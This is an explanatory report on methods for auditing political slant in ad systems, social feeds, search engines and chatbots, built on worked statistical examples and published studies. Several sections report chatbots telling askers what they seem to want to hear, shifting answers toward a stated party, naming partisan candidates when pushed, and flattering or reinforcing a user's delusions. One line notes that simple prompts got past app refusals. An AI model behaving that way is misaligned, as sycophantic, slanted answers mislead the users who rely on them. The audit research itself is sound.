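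They proved that, under their assumptions, such errors make a real skew between paired ads look smaller but do not create one. Suppose an auditor sends a campaign ad and a neutral ad to 2,500 people labelled Black and 2,500 labelled white. The platform shows the neutral ad to 10% of people of each race, and the campaign ad to 8% of people who are actually Black and 12% of people who are actually white. If every label were correct, 40% of the campaign ad's viewers would be Black, compared with 50% of the neutral ad's, and Z would be 3.2.

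Now suppose that half of the people labelled Black are white and that 14% of those labelled white are Black. The campaign ad reaches 10% of the people labelled Black, because the Black half have an 8% chance of seeing it and the white half have a 12% chance. It reaches 11.4% of the people labelled white. The auditor counts 250 viewers labelled Black and 286 labelled white, so the measured Black share is 46.6%. The gap from the neutral ad shrinks from 10 points to 3.4, and Z falls to 1.1, which is not significant.

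The correction works backwards from these counts. Let R be the average of the two groups' chances of seeing the campaign ad, and S the Black group's chance divided by R. Black people then see it at a rate of R × S and white people at a rate of R × (2 − S). The known error rates give two equations:

250 = 2,500 × R × [0.50 × S + 0.50 × (2 − S)]

286 = 2,500 × R × [0.14 × S + 0.86 × (2 − S)]

S cancels in the first equation, giving R = 0.1. The second equation then gives S = 0.8, which recovers the true rates of 8% and 12%. The auditor can use these to estimate that 128 of the campaign ad's 536 viewers are Black (24%), compared with 160 of the neutral ad's 500 (32%). Both shares are below half because the audience contained fewer Black people than the labels suggested. Recalculating Z from these estimates gives 2.9.

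The corrected size of the skew is more reliable than the corrected Z. The formula treats the 128 Black viewers as a count, but the auditor inferred that number from the 250 and the 286. If the platform had no skew, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in this direction about one time in seven, and the correction would make it look significant. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that they model only the expected error, not its variance. Before trusting a corrected Z, an auditor should simulate many pairs of ads with no skew and check how often the corrected Z is significant anyway.

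In simulations with an audience of 10,000 and about 650 views per ad, the uncorrected method missed true skews of roughly 4 to 13 percentage points. Auditors can reduce the errors by keeping only people whose predicted race has a high probability. Raising the required probability from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced the share of white people among those labelled Black from 47% to 38%. But this excludes people whose names are less typical of their group and makes it harder to build a large enough audience.

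The proof assumes that the platform responds to people's actual race, not to the information used to infer it. If the platform selected viewers by neighbourhood, white people whom the method labelled Black because of their address might receive the same ads as their Black neighbours. The labelling errors would then not shrink the measured skew in the same way, and the correction could overstate the skew.

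### Guessed labels in a standardised audit

Paired ads go to the same list, so the same labelling errors affect both. When an audit compares two platforms with different users, errors in guessing age, race or party can differ between the platforms and leave a false gap after standardising, as wrong age labels did in the earlier example of two feeds.

Suppose two platforms both show left-wing users content with an average slant of −0.30 and right-wing users content with an average slant of +0.30, and an auditor correctly guesses the party of 90% of users on each side. If the first platform has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users, 10% of the people labelled right-wing are really left-wing. If 10% of the second platform's users are right-wing, half of the people labelled right-wing are really left-wing, because the mislabelled people come from a much larger left-wing group.

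| | Half of users right-wing | 10% of users right-wing |
|---|---|---|
| Slant for users labelled left-wing | −0.24 | −0.29 |
| Slant for users labelled right-wing | +0.24 | 0.00 |
| Standardised slant, half left and half right | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Gap between the labelled groups | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The platform with few right-wing users appears to lean left by 0.15. The gap between the groups also looks smaller than 0.60, its true size on both platforms. An auditor checking whether people see mostly their own side's content would therefore underestimate the separation, especially on the lopsided platform.

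The same kind of correction works if the auditor can learn the true party of a sample of users on each platform. On the lopsided platform, the slant of 0.00 for users labelled right-wing is an even mixture of the two true slants, and the −0.29 for users labelled left-wing is a mixture of about 99% left and 1% right. Solving the two equations gives true slants of −0.30 for left-wing users and +0.30 for right-wing users. The correction assumes that mislabelled users receive the same content, on average, as others on their true side. That may be false if the auditor guesses party from the accounts people follow, since a conservative who follows mostly left-wing accounts will probably have a more left-leaning feed than other conservatives. The platform may also have suggested those accounts, in which case its recommendations have influenced the auditor's guess.

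## Chatbot audits that vary who is asking

Unlike feeds and ad systems, which select items that others wrote, a chatbot composes a new answer each time, so the person asking can affect its emphasis, its wording and even which facts it includes. Auditors can ask the same question while varying the information the chatbot has about the asker. They have found very large effects when the asker states a party affiliation, and small ones when ChatGPT has only its memory of past conversations.

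### How the asker affects the answer

The most direct way for users to reveal who they are is to say so, for example "I'm a conservative Republican". Memory can also reveal it, but is harder to notice. ChatGPT draws on a summary of a user's earlier conversations, which can include things the user never asked it to remember. The Algorithms+Elections Project researchers point out that even with memory off, the model can often still access a user's full name, rough location and data on how they use the product. A name can suggest sex or ethnicity, and a location can suggest how the neighbours vote.

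A question's wording also gives clues about the asker. One voter might ask what the border crisis has cost Texas, and another what immigration raids have done to the state.

Even wording with no political content can change a model's score. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire that scores people on an economic and a social axis. They used 14 languages and sampled 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and other features. Most models' average scores were in the libertarian left, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format shifted the scores significantly. The researchers attribute the differences between languages to measurement drift rather than distinct cultural reasoning. People who write in different languages could therefore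 get answers with different slants even if the model makes no guess about their politics.

### Forcing a choice when there is no user

An auditor who queries a chatbot directly has no audience to adjust for. On 21 October 2026, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, sent questions about the US midterm elections to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. It used the companies' APIs, which let software query a model directly, and switched web search on. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives the prompt, which asked who to vote for in a particular race and then added, "Name one candidate. Don't hedge, waffle, or list both sides without deciding."

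Convovo asked about each of 479 races three times. Excluding refusals and answers that picked other candidates, GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time. The table gives the full counts, calculated from figures in 林承志's *AI也有政黨傾向？* (2026), which come from Convovo's public data.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
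| Picked the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Refused | 313 | 375 |
| Other | 13 | 24 |
| Total | 1,437 | 1,437 |

As a share of all answers, GPT picked Democrats 75% of the time and Grok picked Republicans 66% of the time.

The name of an electoral race also indicates roughly where the voter lives, but neither model often used this to match local opinion. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, and Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. The remaining districts may include refusals, so these figures don't show how often each model sided with the local majority.

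Both models received the same prompts and no other information about the voter, so differences between their users can't explain the gap and no standardisation is needed. The test shows which way each system leans when it has to choose for a stranger, but little about how strongly it leans. A system with even a slight preference will name the same candidate every time, so a weak preference and a strong one could both produce 97%.

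It also measures the model and its web searches together. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and posts or pages from X in 41%, while GPT relied on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit. Parikh later reran 30 races with search off and the candidates' names supplied. GPT picked the Democrat in 24, picked a Republican in one and declined to choose in the other five. Grok refused in 27 and picked the Democrat in three. When Convovo extended this version to all 479 races, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 races, and GPT did so in 43.

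Parikh concludes that GPT's lean is in its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and that Grok's comes from what it searches for. The first conclusion fits the results well, but the second is less secure because we can't tell from a refusal what Grok would have picked. As 林承志 notes, the rerun also changed two things at once, by removing search and adding the candidates' details. And every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of extra input the researchers had not written and could not see. If that text contained instructions, they might have influenced the searches.

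Grok's behaviour in other tests suggests that its lean depends on the task. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, traced what five models read when answering questions about the 2026 Senate races and found that Grok used the *New York Times* heavily. When the *Washington Post* asked chatbots about contentious issues instead of candidates, all of them, including Grok, leaned left, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*.

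OpenAI objected that Convovo's prompt required a recommendation, and that "the API doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". The consumer apps of both companies refused to answer the same question, so OpenAI is right that the 97% figure doesn't measure the slant that app users see. But Parikh says simple prompts got around the refusals and produced largely similar picks, and argues that the same lean could appear in less direct conversations, such as those about which candidate has the better position on an issue. The objection also doesn't apply to people who use products that other companies have built on the API.

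### Telling the model who is asking

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked each model the same questions several times, changing only the description of the asker. Their paper is titled *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, where sycophancy means telling people what they seem to want to hear. They tested six models from five companies in April 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 30,990 responses.

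The questions came from Pew Research Center's surveys of American adults, Pew's political typology quiz, and the Political Compass Test. The survey questions are the most useful because Pew knows how Democrats and Republicans answered them. For each survey question, Törnberg and Schimmel measured how far the model's answer was from each party's answers.

Suppose a question has three ordered answers and the model gives the first. Among Democrats, 60% gave the first answer, 30% the second and 10% the third. Among Republicans, the figures were 20%, 30% and 50%. The model's answer is then on average 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 steps from Democrats' answers and 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.3 steps from Republicans' answers. Dividing by the maximum of two steps gives distances of 0.25 and 0.65, so the model's answer counts as closer to Democrats. This measure is a normalised Wasserstein distance, based on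 the least movement along the scale needed to turn one set of answers into the other.

The table shows the results for the 500 survey questions on which the two parties differed most. For the last two rows, each question began with a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Description of the asker | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
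|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The ranges cover the six models. All six crossed the midpoint when the asker was a conservative Republican. On the Political Compass Test, five of the six moved from the left of centre to the right, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed left of centre.

This is large-scale accommodation, and it is lopsided. The conservative description brought answers 0.081 closer to Republicans on average, while the progressive one brought them only 0.010 closer to Democrats. The paper's headline figure, that movement to the right was eight times as large as movement to the left, comes from these averages.

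The ratio of eight is unstable because its denominator is close to zero. A second statistical model that used only the distance from Democrats gave a ratio of about 13. When the researchers averaged four runs on that measure, the effect of the progressive description was 0.000, which would make the ratio meaningless. But the conservative description had the larger effect in every model and every check. In the table above, it moved the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, compared with 10 to 17 for the progressive one.

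Part of the asymmetry is a ceiling effect. A model that is already closer to Democrats on 75% of questions can rise by at most 25 points but can fall by 75. Comparing odds instead of percentage points adjusts for this. Going from 75% to 90% triples the odds, from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, while going from 75% to 30% divides them by seven. If equal multiples count as equal steps, the move to the right is a little under twice as large as the move to the left. The ceiling therefore seems to account for much of the difference but not all of it.

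Törnberg and Schimmel also considered whether training had made models resist conservative cues. They rejected this because the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for a conservative asker (a correlation of 0.80). The evidence is thin because it comes from only six models, and the correlation is partly built into the calculation. If all six gave conservative askers identical answers, the ones that started further left would automatically have moved further.

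Another possibility is that the models read the opening sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative Republican. Results from milder descriptions, which don't hint at how the model should answer, suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. When the asker was described as a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, answers still moved to the right, though less far. Describing the asker as a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress had little effect.

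### Whom the models assume is asking

A model that adapts to the asker may, when told nothing about them, tailor its answers to an assumed one. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this on the 30 most partisan questions by asking each model, before it answered, which option the asker wanted to hear. With no description of the asker, the models named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time and the Republicans' preferred option 11% of the time. The share naming the Democrats' option rose only to 87% when the asker was described as a progressive Democrat, but fell to 19% for a conservative Republican.

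The researchers also asked the models to describe the likely asker. In 94% of 353 descriptions, the person was a researcher, pollster, academic or something similar, and 91% cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. In the main experiment, telling the models that the asker was an AI audit researcher at a university changed the share of Democratic-leaning answers by at most five points in any model, which makes sense if the models were already answering as though to a researcher.

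Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard audit partly records how a model accommodates the auditor, though their data suggest this part is small. They replaced the blank description with descriptions of three ordinary people with no stated politics, and measured how much further the answers moved from those of Democrats.

| Description of the asker | Change in distance from Democrats |
|---|---|
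| Progressive Democrat | −0.067 |
| Student doing civics homework | −0.008 |
| Retiree filling in a survey | +0.032 |
| Ordinary American answering a survey | +0.035 |
| Conservative Republican | +0.469 |

If the default lean came mainly from tailoring answers to a left-leaning academic, an ordinary American should have received answers well to the right of the default, but the answers shifted only about 7% as much as they did for a conservative Republican. The models also rated the default asker's politics at 3.9, almost exactly the middle of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). When their output identifies the Democratic answer as the one this asker wants, it may just restate the answer they were about to give.

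The evidence is stronger for conservative users than for auditors. The researchers do not claim that the default lean would disappear under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone could write one, since any prompt suggests some kind of asker. But a single default score is a poor guide to what these models tell someone who has mentioned voting Republican.

### What a change of audience does to the average

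Take round figures from those ranges, so that a chatbot is closer to Democrats on 90% of questions when the asker is a Democrat and on 30% when the asker is a Republican. If d is the Democratic share of its audience and everyone else is Republican, the average is

90% × d + 30% × (1 − d) = 30% + 60% × d

| Audience | Average share closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| 70% Democratic, 30% Republican | 72% |
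| Half and half | 60% |
| 30% Democratic, 70% Republican | 48% |

The average crosses the midpoint when a third of the audience is Democratic. An auditor comparing the first and third audiences would find a 24-point gap and might report that one chatbot leans left and the other slightly right, even though both audiences used the same model. Standardising both audiences to a half-and-half population gives 60% for each. This removes the gap between the audiences, but not the 60-point gap between what Democrats and Republicans receive.

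This calculation assumes that every user states a party. Users who don't state one get the default answers, which in these tests were closer to Democrats on about 75% of questions. If only one user in ten states a party, the three averages become 74.7%, 73.5% and 72.3%, and the gap between the most Democratic and the most Republican audience shrinks from 24 percentage points to 2.4.

An auditor of chatbots therefore needs strata based on both who the user is and what the chatbot knows about them. A Republican who has told the chatbot their party and one who has not may belong in different strata, because the first gets 30% and the second gets 75%. Ordinary survey weighting by party would group them together.

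### Developer interfaces and consumer products

Convovo's main test used developer interfaces, as did Törnberg and Schimmel's experiments. Two audits of other behaviour suggest that such results may not hold for the products people use.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 on ChatGPT's website with the developer versions of the same models. OpenAI says it provides those versions so that outsiders can evaluate how the models behave on the website. The researchers ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model and interface, with another language model playing a user who had conspiratorial or delusional ideas. Two research assistants graded each reply for faults, such as flattery and reinforcing the delusion, and for good responses, such as pushing back.

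GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the developer interface as on the website. With GPT-5 the difference was smaller, and the website did worse. An auditor could not apply one standard correction to results from the developer interface, because it would have to lower the figure for GPT-4o and raise it for GPT-5. Even an accurate correction might not last, since a repeat test of one developer version two months later completely reversed the earlier result.

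The graders often disagreed about individual replies, and 14 conversations per combination is a small sample. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, ran a much larger comparison of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini between March and May 2026. They sent the same test questions to the developer interface and the chat product within seconds of each other, with memory and chat history off. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface, and answers there were slightly more consistent between runs.

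Wang and colleagues then tried to make the developer interface behave like the product. They added publicly circulated versions of the products' built-in instructions and varied the settings for randomness and reasoning. This changed the answers in some cases but did not reliably remove the difference between the interface and the product. Companies rarely reveal which version of a model answers a given chat, so the two may not always have used the same one.

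Neither audit measured political slant, so neither shows how far a political score would move. But they show that auditors can't assume the difference is negligible, or that it cancels out when they compare two companies. In Convovo's test, the same question produced a candidate through one route and a refusal through the other.

### ChatGPT in people's own accounts

Researchers from the Princeton-based Algorithms+Elections Project tested ChatGPT itself. From 31 October to 3 November 2026, they recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent each question through the participant's own account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants told the researchers their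 party, but the researchers did not share this with ChatGPT.

Each person serves as their own comparator, as in the browser-extension study of Twitter. Random variation could still create a false effect of memory, because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. Any two answers will differ a little in slant even if memory does nothing. The researchers therefore estimated

memory effect = average gap between answers in different settings − average gap between answers in the same setting

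where each gap is the size of the difference in slant, regardless of direction.

Suppose that with memory off, the answers to a question score −1 or +1 with equal probability, and that memory adds 1 to every answer, making the scores 0 or +2. Two answers from the same condition are 1 point apart on average, while an answer with memory and one without are 1.5 points apart. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.5, which is half of the true shift because random variation between answers masks the rest. The estimator is good at detecting that memory matters, but it can understate how far memory moves an answer.

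In the actual data, the effect was 0.12 standard deviations (p < 0.001), or roughly 0.1 points on the scale from −3 to +3. A second estimate kept the direction of the change. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05), or about 0.08 points. In the example above, the second estimate would be the full 1 point for a Republican and −1 for a Democrat.

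Some individual scores changed much more than the averages. One Republican in Ohio, who cared most about prescription drug costs, asked whom to vote for and got an answer scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with memory on. A Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer scored 0 with memory off and one scored −3 with memory on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. Only two of the 576 answers to questions about voting made such a recommendation. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and think the slant comes mostly from what the answers emphasise.

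Accommodation did not always make an answer more partisan. In the Ohio case, memory removed a slant towards the Democrats. An auditor who counted only movement towards the user's party would record this as a fault, but measuring distance from zero slant would show an improvement.

Two AI judges, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated the answers. For each question, the researchers showed them the four answers side by side in shuffled order and did not reveal which ones drew on memory. If a judge scored every answer half a point too far left, the error would cancel when the researchers subtracted one answer's score from another's. An error would not cancel if it depended on the content that memory changes, for example if a judge overreacted to a mention of unions that appeared only in the personalised answers. The subtraction also does not show whether human readers would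 give the same scores.

The researchers published these figures six days after the election, call them preliminary, and plan further experiments. The evidence that memory changes the slant is stronger than the evidence that it favours the user's own side.

### Why memory has less effect than a stated party

Going by the Princeton figures, the makeup of ChatGPT's audience would hardly affect its average slant. If memory moves answers 0.08 points towards each user's party, the average for a 70% Democratic audience is only about 0.06 points further left than for a 70% Republican one, on a scale that spans six points. In the worked example with stated parties, the same change in audience moved the average across the midpoint.

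The two results are in units that can't be converted into each other, but there are several reasons to expect memory to have a smaller effect.

A user's chat history may reveal their party less clearly than a direct statement would, since it may consist of recipes and spreadsheet formulas. If memory made the user's party clear for one participant in five, and moved only those answers by 0.5 standard deviations, the average shift across all participants would be 0.10 standard deviations. The small average is therefore compatible with strong accommodation for a minority of users. Sorting participants by what the chatbot's memory of them contained would show whether this happened.

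The questions also gave the model less room to adapt its answers to the user than Törnberg and Schimmel's did. An answer about where Ohio's Senate candidates stand on corruption has to include much the same facts whoever is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel picked the survey questions that divided the parties most and made the model choose one option, so a modest change in its leaning could flip its answer to the other side.

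The Princeton comparator may also have included some of the effect. With memory off, ChatGPT could still have access to a name and a location. If these already moved answers towards the user's presumed politics, subtracting the comparator would remove that part of the effect. Finally, the models differed, and those in the April experiment ran without a consumer product's built-in instructions.

Auditors could test these explanations by controlling what ChatGPT's memory contains. They could create matching accounts whose histories differ in a single conversation, such as one in which the user asks for help with a speech for a local Republican or Democratic group. This would resemble the test of randomised profile details on X. Adding a stated party in some accounts would let auditors directly compare its effect with that of the conversation.

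Turning memory off also doesn't show what ChatGPT would have told a person if they had never used it before. The memory includes parts of past conversations, in which ChatGPT's answers may have influenced the user, much as a follow list reflects a feed's earlier suggestions. And the experiment used the same questions in every account, so it left out any difference in how Democrats and Republicans phrase their questions. Researchers could measure that by collecting questions in participants' own words and sending each one through the accounts of people from both parties.

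### What it would take to weight 160 volunteers

Before weighting the Princeton sample, an auditor would have to choose a target population, such as all US adults, all ChatGPT users, or all people who ask ChatGPT about politics. The last group is by far the smallest.

Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reports a Pew survey of 5,273 US adults from 12 to 18 October 2026. About half of adults use chatbots, but only 8% of adults, or roughly one chatbot user in six, said they were using them for information about the 2026 elections. Most of this group wanted to learn about candidates or issues or to check facts, which is closer to the Princeton questions than to asking for a single name.

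Even the 8% figure is uncertain. The Algorithms+Elections Project researchers cite estimates from 8% to 40%, depending on the survey question. They add that such figures may miss people who read AI-written search summaries, which 65% of Americans say they see at least sometimes.

Weighting also requires knowing the makeup of the group. In a survey the size of Pew's, 8% is about 420 people, enough to estimate rough shares by party or by age but not by fine combinations of the two. Dividing the smaller Princeton sample by three party groups, four age bands and two sexes gives 24 strata averaging fewer than seven participants each, even before accounting for state or how heavily people use ChatGPT.

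The last of these could matter more than age or sex. Suppose 10% of users ask 60% of all political questions, and memory moves the answers they get 0.30 standard deviations towards their own party, compared with 0.05 for everyone else. The average over users is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.08. The average over answers is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.20. To calculate the second figure, an auditor needs to know how many political questions each kind of user asks and how many of those users leave memory on.

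As in other volunteer panels, weighting can't make up for the absence of people who refused to take part. Those who refused because their chat history was too private may have given ChatGPT the most to draw on. Participants could also hide parts of an answer before sharing it. If they hid passages that drew on personal details, the recorded answers would look less personalised than the ones they read.

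OpenAI could fill some of these gaps by publishing the number of political questions by age group and memory setting, without releasing any conversations. It could not easily do the same for party, since most users have never told it theirs. The company would have to guess users' party from their chats, and wrong guesses would distort the weights just as wrong labels distort an audit of ads. A more reliable source would be a random sample of users who report their own party and agree to let researchers count their political questions.

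## Slant scores that depend on readers and raters

Slant scores often depend on people other than the system's users. Some auditors score an outlet by who shares its links, and others ask people to judge how far a text leans. In both cases, the score can change when the sharers or raters change, even if the content and the system's users stay the same. An audit's result can therefore still depend on an audience after the auditor balances the system's users by age, party and other traits.

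### Scoring an outlet by who shares it

For Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, the raw material was a large panel of Twitter users matched to US voter registration records. For each website, the researchers compared the fraction of registered Democrats who had shared its links with the fraction of registered Republicans who had. If d and r are those fractions, a formula that fits this description is

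score = (r − d) / (r + d)

A site scores −1 if only Democrats shared it, +1 if only Republicans did, and 0 if equal fractions of both groups did.

Comparing the fraction of each party that shares a source is a kind of standardisation, because it adjusts the slant scale for the panel's party mix. Suppose a panel has 700 Democrats and 300 Republicans, and 10% of each share a certain newspaper. Comparing the fractions gives a score of 0. Averaging over the 100 people who shared it, with Democrats as −1 and Republicans as +1, gives −0.40, because the panel has more Democrats. Green, McCabe and colleagues (2025) averaged over shares in much this way in *Curation Bubbles*. The political links in their data had an average score of −0.39 on Twitter but only about −0.12 on Facebook, which fits Twitter's more left-leaning membership at the time. A score of −0.39 was therefore typical for Twitter, and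 is weak evidence that an article leaned left.

Scores based on the fraction of each party that shares an outlet can still shift if one party's readers leave. Suppose 2% of Democrats and 2% of Republicans share a newspaper, so it scores 0. A Republican politician then attacks the paper, and half of its Republican sharers stop sharing it. The score falls to (0.01 − 0.02)/(0.01 + 0.02), or −0.33, even though the paper's coverage hasn't changed. If the paper supplies three of the ten news links on a typical results page, the page's average moves 0.10 to the left, and an auditor who had updated the scores might report that Google had moved left. Green and colleagues warn that such scores can make reputations self-fulfilling. If Republicans avoid the *New York Times* because they think it leans left, it will have a left-leaning audience whatever it publishes.

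An auditor can prevent false trends by keeping the scores fixed, but the audit will then miss real changes in what an outlet publishes. Account scores based on followers, like those in the matched study of Twitter users, have the same weakness. People also sometimes share an article to denounce it.

### What the scores showed about Google

Robertson and colleagues recruited 187 people shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 and collected their Google results with a browser extension. They found little evidence of a "filter bubble", in which personalisation confines people to their own side. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top, so Google's ranking made the page's average slant more right-leaning than it would have been if every link had counted equally.

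To measure the effect of ranking, the auditor uses an average that gives higher links more weight. They average the first link alone, then the first two, then the first three, and so on, and take the mean of those averages. If three links, from top to bottom, score +0.3, 0 and −0.6, the running averages are +0.3, +0.15 and −0.1, and their mean is +0.12. The plain average is −0.10, so ranking moves the page's score 0.22 to the right.

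That 0.22 depends on the outlets' scores relative to one another, so shifting the zero point by adding the same amount to every score would not change it. But if the top outlet lost Republican sharers and its score fell from +0.3 to 0, the measured effect of ranking would shrink to 0.13, even though Google had kept the same links in the same order.

*Search Media and Elections* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2019) collected daily Google results for candidates in the six months before the 2018 midterms. It also found that the sources shown for Democratic and Republican candidates had largely similar partisanship. According to Stanford News, it also scored each source by who shared it on Twitter, using a method developed for coverage of the 2016 election.

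In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) compared what people saw on Google with what they chose. The table shows the gap in average source score between strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in the search results they saw | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| News they followed from those results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
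| All the news sites they visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Demographics and search wording explained most of the small gap in the first row. For example, participants over 65 saw more right-leaning news than those under 25. But Google suggests searches as people type, so adjusting for wording could remove some of Google's own influence.

The scale itself partly produces the gap in the last row. A site counts as right-leaning because Republicans on Twitter share it, so other Republicans are likely to visit it more than Democrats do. The table is still good evidence that people's choices separated the two parties more than Google's results did, but it is much weaker evidence of how partisan the articles were.

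### Articles that don't match their outlet

Giving each outlet a single score also hides differences between its articles. In the Twitter data that Green and colleagues used, the *Wall Street Journal* scored −0.34, close to the platform's average. But its stories with the most Republican audiences were largely conservative opinion pieces, while those with the most Democratic audiences were news reports that were good for Democrats or bad for Republicans. If a search engine showed Republicans the opinion pieces and Democrats the news reports, an audit using outlet scores would find no difference.

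Green and colleagues asked graduate students and postdocs to judge which party 1,000 stories would appeal to. The raters' judgements correlated at 0.75 with scores based on who shared each story, and at 0.55 with the outlets' scores. The researchers deliberately included many stories whose audiences differed from their outlet's usual audience, so the gap between the two correlations would probably be smaller in a random sample. Only 5% of *New York Times* stories had audiences substantially different from the newspaper's average, but such stories were much more common at outlets with scores near zero.

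Scoring the text itself can reveal differences in slant that no audience score could. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing the Partisanship of Google Search*, used a list of partisan words to score the short extracts Google shows under each link, and compared them with the full pages. The extracts were generally more partisan than the pages. An outlet score would have been the same for both.

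### Opposite answers about the same election

Two audits of Google before the 2024 US presidential election produced seemingly conflicting results. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (Makhortykh, Rorhbach and colleagues, 2025) classified media sources by leaning and found that Google and Bing both prioritized left-leaning ones. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (Damião, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) instead classified the issues that appeared in headlines and web addresses. In searches for the most important election issues, 83% of Google's classified results concerned topics that mattered more to Republican voters. Without the economy, which mattered to many voters on both sides, the figure was 62%.

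Both results can be right, since an article about immigration in a left-leaning newspaper counts as left on the first scale and right on the second. The searches also differed, since Makhortykh and colleagues included some about the candidates.

Neither result establishes that Google's ranking favours a side. Damião and colleagues note that many widely trusted US outlets count as left-leaning, so a preference for them may reflect the news available. Their measure counts an article attacking deportations as coverage of a Republican topic. It also relies on an audience, because it uses pre-election surveys to assign issues to parties. If Democrats became as worried about immigration as Republicans, the same results page would look more balanced.

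### Asking people to judge the text

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) had members of the public judge chatbot answers directly. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, covering 24 models and 30 political topics. Raters compared answers head to head without knowing which model wrote them, so company reputation could not influence them.

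Raters from both parties saw nearly all the models as leaning left. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, gives more detail:

| Finding | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions on which both parties saw nearly all models as left-leaning | 18 of 30 |
| Companies whose models Republicans saw as slanted | 8 of 8 |
| Companies whose models Democrats saw as slanted | 7 of 8 |
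| Company with the largest perceived slant | OpenAI, four times Google's |
| Companies statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average | Google and DeepSeek |

Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did. Both groups rated xAI's models as having the second-largest left-leaning slant, despite the company's advertised commitment to unbiased output. All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the companies have since released newer ones.

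An average slant score can hide how one group of raters sees a model. In Harrison's summary, Google's and DeepSeek's models counted as neutral overall, yet Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, including those two.

### Weighting the raters

When the two parties judge a text differently, its average score depends on how many raters come from each. The table shows scores for three imaginary chatbots, from −1 (left) to +1 (right).

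| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Chatbot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' rating | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.25 |
| Republicans' rating | −0.50 | −0.30 | −0.35 |
| Average, 70% Democratic raters | −0.22 | +0.05 | −0.28 |
| Average, equal numbers | −0.30 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| Average, 70% Republican raters | −0.38 | −0.15 | −0.32 |

Chatbot B scores as right-leaning when Democrats make up more than 60% of the raters and left-leaning when they make up less. A and C always score as left-leaning, but they swap places in the ranking as the mix of raters changes. An auditor can weight the raters to match all adults, all voters or the chatbot's own users, and each choice is defensible. A company that wants its chatbot to look neutral could pick whichever population gives the lowest slant score.

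Agreement between the parties on the direction of a slant is stronger evidence than any of these averages, because changing the mix of Democrats and Republicans cannot reverse that direction. Democrats also have little reason to call an answer left-leaning if they think it is correct, so their view that most models leaned left is harder to dismiss as partisanship than the same view from Republicans.

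But raters of both parties may agree because they had heard that chatbots lean left and expected to see it. An average of −0.10 among Democrats could also come from half of them giving −0.40 and the other half +0.20. If the panel had recruited too many of the Democrats who gave −0.40, weighting by party would not correct the error.

An audit that uses human ratings therefore needs to weight its raters as well as its users. Suppose a feed shows different content to members of each party, and members of both parties rate all of it.

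| | Democrats' rating | Republicans' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Content shown to Democrats | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Content shown to Republicans | +0.40 | 0.00 |

If users are split evenly between the two parties, Democratic raters give the feed an average of +0.15 and Republican raters give it −0.25. Both groups see the same posts, but each thinks the feed favours the other party. Weighting the users differently would change both averages but not the 0.40 gap between them.

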